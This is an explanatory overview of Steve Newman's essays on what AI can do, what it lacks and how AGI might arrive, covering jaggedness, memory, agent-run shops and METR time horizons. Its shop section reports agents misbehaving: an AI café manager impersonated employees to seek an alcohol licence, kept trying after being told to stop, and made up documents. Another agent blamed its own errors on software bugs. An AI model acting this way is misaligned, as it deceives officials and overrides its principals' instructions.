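# Steve Newman's Second Thoughts essays on what AI can do, what it lacks and the path to AGI

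## Steve Newman, his definition of AGI and why AI abilities are uneven

Steve Newman is a software engineer who writes *Second Thoughts*, a newsletter about what artificial intelligence can do and where it is heading. He co-founded Writely, the startup that became Google Docs, which he calls his biggest claim to fame in *About This Blog*. He also started Scalyr and roughly half a dozen other software companies, and left Scalyr's acquirer in early 2023. Newman learned to program in 1975, and the newsletter was first called *Am I Stronger Yet?*, a joke about how much a programmer ought to learn from nearly fifty years of bugs. He is now part of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which runs The Curve, a yearly Berkeley gathering of AI researchers, lab executives, safety activists, politicians and journalists. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, quotes Newman's opening remarks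 from that October: "It's becoming impossible for any one of us to make sense of developments."

In his essays, Newman often asks why AI systems beat specialists on very hard tests but fail at work that an ordinary employee does without thinking. Most of these systems are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are neural networks that companies train on very large amounts of text. After training, the developer freezes the network, so the model has only what it learned in training and whatever fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting, for example in a browser or a codebase. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Researchers call a system's capabilities jagged when it is superhuman at some tasks and fails at others that people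 find easy.

### What would count as AGI

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), Newman reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that could take over more than 95% of the economy's work from people at a competitive cost. That share also covers jobs that do not exist yet. He chose that threshold because he thinks seriously world-changing effects might begin roughly there.

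This is a demanding standard. A system that matches an accountant but costs five times the accountant's salary would not meet it. Neither would a system that takes over all of today's jobs while people move into new ones it cannot do. Read literally, economic activity includes plumbing and nursing as well as desk work.

In *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, published in *Second Thoughts* in early 2025, Newman complains that forecasters predict AGI when nobody in the field has bothered to describe what people do. He points to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had guessed that 2026 or 2027 would bring a model with the full range of human abilities, working at Nobel-prize standard in many fields. Newman gathered a group that included a senior staff member at a leading lab, an economist and the founder of a startup building agents, and they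 began to list jobs and the places where an AI would fail. One example is planning a child's summer, which means tracking hundreds of constraints on camps, dates and ages, and carrying on slow conversations with several families about which constraints really matter. Another is turning $100,000 of seed money into $1 million of profit, a test that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI had proposed. The group used these cases to draw up a list of missing skills, headed by learning and memory.

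Newman's complaint is right in substance, but he overstates it, because catalogues of human work do exist. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites the US government's occupational database, which lists 232 work activities, and a European one that lists about 14,000 skills. But nobody had measured AI against more than a small fraction of them.

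Other people think AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued this in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*. They start from the word "general". Older AI systems did one task each, whereas a leading language model handles a very wide range of subjects, tasks and languages, including jobs its developers never planned for, and takes instructions in ordinary prose. They granted that the models had many flaws, but compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was feeble by later standards and is still recognised as general-purpose.

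Newman and Norvig could agree on every fact about a given model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Newman's definition is about replacement and Norvig's is about breadth. Other definitions widen the disagreement. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from The Curve in October 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs the research centre CSET, complains that people have slid from "everything a human can do" to "all the cognitive tasks", which she calls a huge difference. A year later, in a talk that Pariser describes, she sketched a "minimum viable superintelligence" that works alone for long periods, keeps learning, and beats all humans at many things, but perhaps never manages to braid a child's hair. Such a machine could be superintelligent in her sense and still miss Newman's 95% if manual work makes up enough of the economy.

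The quarrel is about facts as well as words. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, Newman writes that current AIs are not AGI and adds, "But I don't know why." He offers memory, continuous learning (taking in new skills during a task and keeping them), judgement and insight as candidates, and calls all of them debatable. He is sure that something is missing because the systems still fail at so many tasks, though evidence could overturn that claim.

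### Why machines pass us at some things first

Newman (2025) begins his account of the unevenness with human weaknesses, and his first example in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* is multiplication. To multiply two 1,000-digit numbers, you multiply every pair of digits and add up the results, which takes a few million tiny operations. He estimates that a phone can do this on the energy in 0.00003 grams of fat. A person would need weeks and would almost certainly make a mistake. People are terrible at this task because evolution never fitted them for it, not because anything in physics or mathematics makes it hard. They manage only by using an enormous, flexible brain to manipulate single digits.

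The contest between people and computers is closer in chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it needed 480 custom chips and won two games, drew three and lost one. Today Stockfish, a free program, could easily beat Magnus Carlsen while running on a laptop, but no chess engine can do a lifetime of human play in one second. Newman's explanation is that chess combines strategic patterns, which human brains process rather well, with the exploration of thousands of lines of play, which they do badly. Machines pulled far ahead only after programmers combined brute-force search with neural networks that supply something like judgement.

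By early 2025 he thought exams were going the same way. The "reasoning" models of the time, which work through many written steps before they answer, solved about a quarter of the problems on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests that are extremely difficult even for specialists. Newman attributed this to speed and a vast store of memorised facts and patterns, and doubted that the models had better judgement than the specialists. He thinks machines overtake people by "finding a new way to play the game", and will do so last at the skills that best suit the human brain. He leaves open whether raising a child or running a company will be next or is a different kind of challenge altogether. But he sees no reason to think that human ability is the upper limit in any field, including scientific research.

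Newman had almost finished the essay when he noticed that he had restated Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers reached adult level at intelligence tests or checkers fairly easily but could not match a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The usual explanation is that natural selection has had a very long time to improve seeing and moving, and almost none to improve algebra.

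This argument risks being circular. Newman has an independent measure for multiplication, because he can count the operations and show how few it needs. He has no such count for chess, the bar exam or corporate strategy, so "evolution didn't fit us for this" can easily become a label for whatever machines have just learned to do.

In the same essay, Newman also says, almost in passing, that the easier something is to measure, the easier it is to automate. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who helped to popularise the word "jagged", has since given a fuller explanation based on the same idea. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and an automatic check rewards success. Ability therefore peaks in subjects where such a check exists, especially mathematics and code. Toner gives the same reason, and cites business strategy and event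 planning as areas that lack a good reward signal. She also gives causes unrelated to rewards. A colleague of hers manages grant money through several awkward university portals, with partly outdated guidance and exceptions that depend on knowing whom to ring, and nobody can paste all that into a context window. Some work also involves adversaries who are trying to make the system fail, and some is physical.

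The evolutionary and training explanations mostly predict the same things, but they differ on ARC-AGI-1, a set of small visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. People find the puzzles natural, yet a computer can mark the answers. In February 2025 Newman used ARC-AGI-1 as his example of a measurable test where people still held the advantage. OpenAI's o3 model had needed about $2,900 per problem to score well, while he usually saw the key idea within ten seconds. He rightly warned readers not to rely on the example. Morris and colleagues give scores of 41% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, against a human average of 64.2%. Such quick improvement on a test that suits human brains but is easy to mark favours the training explanation, though two models on one benchmark are thin evidence.

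Those figures come from an attempt to turn jaggedness into a number. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, start with a model's score x on each task and express it in human terms, using the average μ and standard deviation σ of a human group:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They clip z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman result can't swamp the rest. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of that list:

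J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. A model that performs at the same level on every task gets zero, whether that level is low or high.

| Model | Competition mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

On this toy calculation the newer model is both stronger and less jagged. The DeepMind group offer it as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are too few to show much more. Their wider point, that a model looks jagged only because its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours, supports Newman's habit of looking at the human side first. The index also has the gap he complained about. It can include a task only if somebody has scored a model and a human sample on it, and nobody has those scores for planning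 a child's summer.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Newman's essay on what people do opens with a line from Jack Morris, who found it strange that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a trivial family, have real part ½. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The joke works only if proving a great theorem is the kind of narrow, exam-like task that suits machines.

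A mathematician objected in the comments under the *Second Thoughts* essay that anyone who settled a major conjecture would need to manage complexity, monitor their progress, use judgement, learn along the way and come up with new ideas. This is roughly Newman's own list of what AI lacked. A research problem, unlike an exam question, has no author with a solution in mind. The commenter allowed that AI might find a brute-force route, as in chess, but doubted it because mathematics, unlike chess, has deep structure.

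By that August, Newman had a partial answer. He wrote in *35 Thoughts* that AI was doing well on FrontierMath, but mostly "the wrong way", either by using an obscure theorem that happened to make the problem easy or by grinding out a long calculation. He suspected that solving such problems with insight would not be a short step from there, but added that this "could be cope".

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the code proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis and running the proof through several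 independently written checkers. Almost nobody had expected it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was still 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July.

Alpöge's own statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, is the best evidence on method. Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, depends on making a certain object vanish repeatedly at the same points, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge saw that two different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the similar situation in number theory. The substitute for repeated vanishing was a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry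 highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain about √X links long. Alpöge expected that one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Near the end, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains how the parts of the argument fit together. The chains of lifts, along with many other tools, give an upper bound on certain sums over primes, and the bound holds throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. A zero to the right of the critical line would make the sums exceed the bound in those stretches, so there are no such zeros. A mirror symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros on the left.

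So the commenter was right that someone had to choose the analogy, hold an argument of 175,187 files together and think of √X, but had assumed that only humans would do this. By Alpöge's account, he largely set the direction, while Claude supplied much of the technical mastery and at least one idea that startled an expert. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has no insight at all, but it doesn't show that AI can direct a long project itself. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, emphasizes this limitation in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician.

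Both of Newman's mechanisms are visible in the work, but neither explains it. Breadth of knowledge mattered a great deal. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). But that knowledge was used to carry out an idea, and no single obscure theorem made the problem easy.

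An earlier attempt came closer to pure brute force. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, then offered little more than encouragement. By Anthropic's account, the model tried 650 ideas without success, then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new, improved lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. But the number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American, for *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, that he saw "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis itself. The timeline Alpöge attached to his statement starts instead with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and reaches the full theorem on 16 November. The comparison isn't clean, because months had passed and the model may have changed as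 well as the human guidance. Still, the full proof came from a collaboration built around an analogy, while a massive search with little direction had produced a partial result.

Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue, "an absolutely amazing use of brute force" that did not carry over to much else. Written out in prose, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but much of that length proved unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that it passed every check. Marcus's stronger point is that the work depended on Lean and its library of two million lines of formal mathematics, for which medicine and business have no equivalent. This fits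 the training explanation, because in mathematics a machine can find out for certain whether it is right. Success there supports the mathematical half of Morris's joke, but is weak evidence about weekend trips and leaves the half about Boston untested.

Newman's other worry about AI mathematics was that it might produce proofs without the understanding that gives them most of their value. It is not yet clear whether he was right to worry. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how "digested" they were and put this one last. Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, immediately began writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright.

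## The skills he says are missing, and how deep the gaps are

### How his list changed

Newman has tried three times to say what AI lacks, first in April 2024, when GPT-5 was rumoured to be imminent. He wrote that agents able to act independently in the world would need "fundamental advances" in memory, exploration, robust reasoning and creative insight. AutoGPT, an early agent built on GPT-4, illustrates most of these gaps. It lost track of what it was doing, kept repeating failed actions, and made plans far too complicated for the job. Later that year, Newman used a tightly plotted novel as an example of work that requires creative insight.

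Newman revisited his list in his essay *GPT-5*, after the model launched in August 2025. Context windows had grown from 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-4 Turbo to 400,000 in GPT-5 and a million in Google's Gemini, but he did not count that as a fundamental advance in memory. He accepted that reasoning models might be a fundamental advance in exploration and reasoning. He found insight hard to assess, though a lack of it didn't seem to be what was causing agents trouble.

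Meanwhile, Newman's discussion group had come up with a longer list, which he published in Second Thoughts in early 2025.

| Missing capability | An example of where it matters |
|---|---|
| Managing complexity | Keeping characters and plot details consistent through a whole novel |
| Metacognition and dynamic planning | Noticing that you keep making the same error, then changing the plan or asking for help |
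| Learning and memory | Keeping up with new features and bugs as a software support specialist |
| Using outside information | Searching a company's intranet and deciding which pages to trust |
| Judgement | Deciding whether a struggling start-up should change course |
| Creativity and insight | Finding the one idea that makes a blog post memorable |

Planning a child's summer requires several of these skills at once. The planner has to keep track of the constraints and know whether to follow up with a parent or assume an answer.

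This list no longer has a separate entry for reasoning, and it adds metacognition and judgement. Newman explains that weak models fail too early for the later problems to show. In 2024 it had not occurred to him to ask whether GPT-5 would be able to set priorities. In Second Thoughts he compares this to the film shows at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference he used to attend. One year he would marvel at how real an adventurer looked by torchlight, and the next year he would laugh at how cartoonish the hair had been. By August 2025 he had stopped offering a firm list and said he didn't know what was missing. Another candidate had just emerged with GPT-5, which could solve doctoral-level problems but often misjudged which questions needed any thought before it answered.

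This is honest, but it makes his view hard to refute, because no amount of progress counts against him if a new gap replaces every one that closes. Memory is the exception, because he has named it every time. Newman's group was unsure how deep most of the other gaps were. For insight, it might be enough to ask a model for 20 ideas and have it pick the best. But the group broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last gaps to close, and that closing them would require significant advances in architecture, the basic design of the network.

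### Why he puts learning first

People get better at a job by doing it, but a frozen language model doesn't. Newman writes, "Everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job." He compares the model to an employee on day one, who has to look everything up and ask whom to go to with questions.

Developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, far more than any single project supplies. To learn at work, a model would therefore need to learn from very few examples, in addition to having its network unfrozen. Newman thinks this ability, called sample efficiency, matters more as tasks get longer. In reinforcement learning, each attempt yields roughly one bit of information, which is whether it worked. That is tolerable when an attempt takes a minute, but month-long projects would yield only about one bit a month.

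His main illustration is driving. A teenager learns in less than 100 hours of practice, whereas Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours by August 2025 and were still working up to highways and snow. Each million hours is 10,000 times the teenager's 100, which is the figure in his subtitle. A reader replied that learning to drive really takes about fifteen years, since nobody lets a week-old baby drive. Fifteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 88,000 hours, so if all of it counts as training, the ratio drops from 10,000 to about 11.

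Neither ratio is a fair measure. Most of childhood has little to do with driving. Waymo's total is the time its cars have spent on the road, which may be far more than they needed to learn. A robotaxi company also can't accept the accident rate of new teenage drivers. And the teenager starts with a brain that evolution has tuned. Newman guesses that its design reflects hundreds of millions of optimised decisions, far more than anyone has put into a language model.

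A good part of the argument still holds despite the reader's objection. At work, the important thing is how quickly a learner picks up something new, given what it already knows. The teenager draws on fifteen years of walking, cycling and watching traffic to learn a new skill in under 100 hours. A language model starts a new job having read far more than any person, so it should be able to learn similarly quickly if its knowledge transfers as well as the teenager's does.

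Newman doubts that models can pick up an idea from a few examples in the context window, though he often hears that they can. He is skeptical because ARC-AGI puzzles supply exactly that kind of example, and models still struggled with the newer versions of the test. He suggests that examples may only help a model retrieve something it learned in training.

This is the weakest part of his case. When the Second Thoughts essay was posted on a forum, one commenter replied that models often fail these puzzles because they don't see them properly. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives some evidence for that. When an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, the models did much worse. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems as text instead of images.

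His argument about memory has held up better. He made it most fully in an early essay, *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*. Suppose your cable box dies and a technician is coming tomorrow afternoon. You remember that you have a planning session then, that Bob could cover for you, and that the last technician had trouble parking, so your wife should take the car to work. You would never have thought to look for the fact about parking, but a chain of loose associations brought it to mind. Newman thinks selecting the right facts is often the hard part of solving a problem.

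A language model has no comparable place to keep such facts. It can't add them to its weights, the connection strengths it acquired in training. The context window can hold them for a while, but longer windows are very expensive, and the model can't set parts of its memory aside, bring them back and consolidate them as people do. A developer can add a database that stores old conversations and fetches the passages closest in meaning to the current question. Newman doubts that this search would choose the parking problem over the fact that the last technician was called Chip. Whatever it finds has to go into the context window as text, as if an assistant were reading your memories to you one word at a time.

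Parts of the essay have dated. Newman worried, for example, that a chatbot with an ever-growing history could never cross an item off its to-do list, but a modern agent can edit a file. Choosing what to remember is still hard. Newman takes attention as the example to follow. Language models use it to pick out the earlier words that matter most for the next one. Researchers built attention into the network and trained everything together, and Newman thinks long-term memory needs to be built and trained the same way. That may be harder, because the system would have to find a few facts among millions instead of thousands.

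### Agents in charge of shops

Newman's best evidence from 2025 comes from people who gave AI systems small real-world projects to run. In one of them, which he recounts in Second Thoughts, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a mini-store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. It quickly found suppliers when somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it also invented a payment account, and at one stage promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It sold some products at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost, and let customers talk it into giving things away. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount because 99% of the customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within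 days.

In AI Village, a project that sets several leading models to work towards a goal while people watch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks struggling to open a merchandise store. It blamed software bugs, but most of the problems were its own misclicks and badly filled-in forms. It emailed a helpdesk and then ignored the reply. Later the organisers told the models to complete as many games as possible in a week. GPT-5 played Minesweeper at about the level of random guessing and spent roughly four and a half of the week's fifteen hours on a score sheet that it kept failing to share.

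Newman concluded that robust agents were "still years away". But only the discount codes example clearly shows a failure to learn. GPT-5 probably couldn't see the Minesweeper board accurately, and Newman was puzzled that it carried on anyway. That looks more like a failure of judgement.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the AI Village models had raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Wiblin thought they had achieved little. He says they no longer got completely lost, as earlier models had, but spent far too much time planning instead of acting.

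Andon Labs had moved on to real premises. In Stockholm, an AI manager hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for outdoor seating, although it made up the floor plan. It ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no way to cook them. It also posed as an Andon employee to try to get an alcohol licence, then tried again under another employee's name after people told it to stop. The café sold about $10,400 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. A San Francisco shop run by Claude went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent.

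Those losses are hard to interpret, because most new cafés fail and nobody gave a human manager the same premises and money. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine, at least has an estimate of human performance. Models were finishing with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, but the designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. Even this trend is hard to interpret, because the simulation rewards cutthroat tactics and some recent models have earned less after training that made them more ethical.

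Wiblin describes the change as one from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He says the main remaining weakness is strategy. The models rarely step back to work out how to make money, and the San Francisco shop's manager hardly thinks about the long term. This suggests that poor judgement may be holding these agents back at least as much as poor memory. AI does much better on well-defined work. In OpenAI's GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, AI graders prefer the human answer over Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

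Newman has become a heavy user of agents. In Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, from early 2026, he describes building personal tools that connect to his email, messages and calendar. One of them summarises the newsletters and podcasts he follows and saves him an hour a day. He has also found that you can sometimes get round agents' poor judgement by telling them to explore every path instead of choosing the right one, because the work takes so little effort. But he thought they were still not ready to deal with scammers or sharp negotiators, or even to edit a document while someone else was editing it. That last weakness could matter in planning a child's summer, which involves a lot of other people changing their plans. Giving a personal agent access to more of your accounts makes it more useful but also lets it do more damage.

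### Engineering, new architecture or a different kind of AI

Newman's critics disagree about how much work it will take to close the remaining gaps. Adam Khoja is one of more than thirty researchers who defined AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their measure gives equal weight to ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Khoja and Hiscott argue that ordinary research and engineering will probably close nearly all the remaining gaps. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% fifteen months later, against a human average of 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott are more speculative about intuitive physics, where the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible.

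The exception is long-term memory storage, where both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Khoja and Hiscott write that models can imitate it with a large context window, but not over weeks or months. They think long-term memory storage needs a "standard breakthrough", on the scale of the first reasoning models, but probably not a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

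Khoja agrees with Newman about which gap is the hardest, and they differ mainly over its size. Khoja's measure also requires a breakthrough in continual learning, because a model that scores zero on one of ten equally weighted abilities can't get above 90%, and he sets the bar for AGI at 95%. He gives a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, so his forecast depends on continual learning arriving soon. His reasons for expecting this are mostly that the labs are now working on it and that people like Dario Amodei think existing ideas may be enough. The average is also a strange way to measure progress if, as he and Hiscott say, a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest ability. GPT-5 could score 57% on this measure and still be useless for a job that depends on the missing ability.

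The forum commenter who raised the problem with sight goes further than Khoja and denies any difference in kind. The commenter argues that models can already learn continuously, using methods that work poorly but are getting better, like everything else. Newman conceded in the Second Thoughts discussion that he hadn't supported his claims and that the essay was "a vibes piece". But he still felt that some of this progress amounted to "climbing a ladder to get closer to the moon".

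Others agree with Newman. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would not go away in the next few years, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points to the labs' own behaviour. They pay a supply chain of companies to build practice environments that teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel, and he argues that this work would be pointless if models were soon going to teach themselves on the job. The argument is suggestive, but a lab that expected continual learning in three years would still want a product that could use Excel now.

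Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, made agents good enough for people to hand over substantial programming projects. Wiblin points out that, as far as he could tell, this happened without any progress on continual learning. At least for well-specified work, that counts against Newman's 2024 claim that agents would need a fundamental advance in memory. In Second Thoughts, Newman accepts that there was a "phase change" in late 2025, but he didn't change his mind about memory. He wrote that developing it fully for agents "may be as large a project" as developing language models was.

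On the other side, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Progress so far is more modest. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes continual learning as "arriving in pieces". In its example, a user corrects a system, someone patches the prompt, and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back. Such a system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

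Many of the pieces are written notes. Superpowers, a tool Newman describes, has an agent write down a new skill. To test the note, it invents a task that needs the skill, checks that the agent fails without the note, and then checks whether the agent succeeds with it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write and use such notes well, but its author had not tried it. If any lasting change counts as learning, an agent that rereads its own notes already learns. Notes also avoid a problem Newman raised in Second Thoughts. He doubted that developers could merge what thousands of separate copies had learned into a single model, because an apprentice accountant's network would have changed in a different direction from a therapist's and would be full of clients' secrets. A client's name is much easier to remove from a text file than from a network. But a file still has to go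 through the context window, so most of his old objections to databases also apply to notes.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, thinks better notes won't be enough. He expects AGI to come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI, not from language models. He argues that language models get most of their abilities from imitating text that people wrote, whereas humanity built language, science and industry without anyone to copy. In his view, imitation can reproduce what an expert knows at a given moment, but becoming an expert requires a learning process that keeps changing the learner. If he is right, Khoja's missing tenth is a sign that the whole approach is wrong.

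Readers of Astral Codex Ten have argued over a similar claim, that no amount of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will turn an imitator into a continual learner. One of them suspects the obstacle is economic, and the big companies would try harder if their current methods stopped producing results. The Riemann proof counts against any strong version of Byrnes's view, since Claude contributed an idea that surprised an expert in the field. It doesn't settle the matter, because contributing an idea to a project doesn't show that the model itself has lastingly improved. A better test would be whether an agent running on the same model does the same job better in its sixth month than in its first.

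On memory, Newman is closer to Byrnes than to Khoja, but he doesn't dismiss the current approach. In a reply to a reader of Second Thoughts, he said that current models have an "impoverished memory hierarchy", that it wasn't obvious how to fix this within the existing designs, and that "something will have to give at some point". In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026), he described agents that work unattended for longer and longer, and he expected advances to continue indefinitely. He thought a start-up might overtake OpenAI and Anthropic with a new approach to AI, but that the two leaders were at least as likely to adopt the approach themselves.

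## Whether AI can do a software engineer's whole job

### Coding and engineering

In a 2023 debate on the forum LessWrong, someone asked how an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still be unable to do an OpenAI engineer's job. Newman, who comments there as snewman, answered from his own experience. He had won silver at the Olympiad twice in high school, when he had already been programming for almost ten years, but he said that at that age he "would not have been much of an asset to an engineering team". He didn't know how to plan a project, organise a codebase, write maintainable code, or spot what a badly written requirements document had left out. Almost two and a half years after his first medal, he was still struggling to debug a fairly simple data-structure exercise for a college class.

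Coding, in this sense, means writing a program that does what somebody has asked for. Engineering also includes working out what to build, fitting it into what already exists and keeping it working for years. Newman objected to people who saw that GPT-4 could code and concluded that it would soon be able to engineer. He compared this to watching a robot chisel competently and expecting it to match any human sculptor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, wasn't convinced. He replied that coding was a significant part of the company's research, and that many of the things GPT-4 couldn't yet do looked achievable within a few years.

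The Olympiad story shows that a person can have one of the two skills without the other. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a model trains on far more code than any teenager has seen.

### Why a long project is more than a pile of short ones

Newman asked in Second Thoughts in August 2025 why an AI that can handle a ten-minute software project might fail at a twenty-minute one, when a robot that can assemble 10 Ikea bookshelves can assemble 20. He answered that every task mixes skills at several levels, from writing one line of code to dividing a month's work into components that will fit together. Larger tasks need more of the high-level skills, which people also find harder. The mix varies even among tasks of the same length, since building one elaborate model aeroplane takes different skills from building 20 bookshelves. He thinks this variation is why success falls gradually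 as tasks get longer.

He also argues that working on the parts of a project changes the plan for the whole. When he finishes one part, he has new code, but he may also have learned something about the old code, found a handy way to test it, or noticed something odd in the data. Twenty such small discoveries can eventually make him rethink his approach. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, the discoveries are lost too, which is one reason he cares so much about continuous learning.

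Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks long projects are easier to divide than short ones. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she explains that you can't split a one-hour bug fix by giving one person the error message and another the print statement, but separate teams can work on a checkout page and an inventory panel. She sees most large software projects as "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If she is right, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size, with some assigning the work and all keeping good records.

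Cotra doubts this would work completely. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, and could write far more documentation than people do. Much depends on whether documents can capture the discoveries Newman describes. They can record a trick for testing code, but may not convey a growing suspicion that the whole design is wrong.

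Newman also worries about how developers judge the work. Code can give the right output and still be needlessly long, duplicate existing code, or make the next change harder. A codebase maintained mostly by AI might slowly accumulate these problems, although he thought tireless agents might also keep one in better order than people do. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives some evidence for the worry. Human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Maintainers reject human work too, so the rejections don't all count against AI.

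### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures progress by asking how long a task would take a human expert. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is:

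p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not necessarily how long GPT-5 worked on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it also doesn't mean GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

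Newman's essay cited a doubling time of about seven months, with a footnote saying that it might recently have fallen to four. A work month is about 167 hours, so getting there from GPT-5 takes:

log₂(167 / 2.28) ≈ 6.2 doublings

| Starting point | Doubling time | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 (2 h 17 min) | 7 months | 43 | March 2029 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (2 h 17 min) | 4 months | 25 | September 2027 |
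| Leading models, November 2026 (about 40 h) | 3.6 months | 7 | Mid-2027 |

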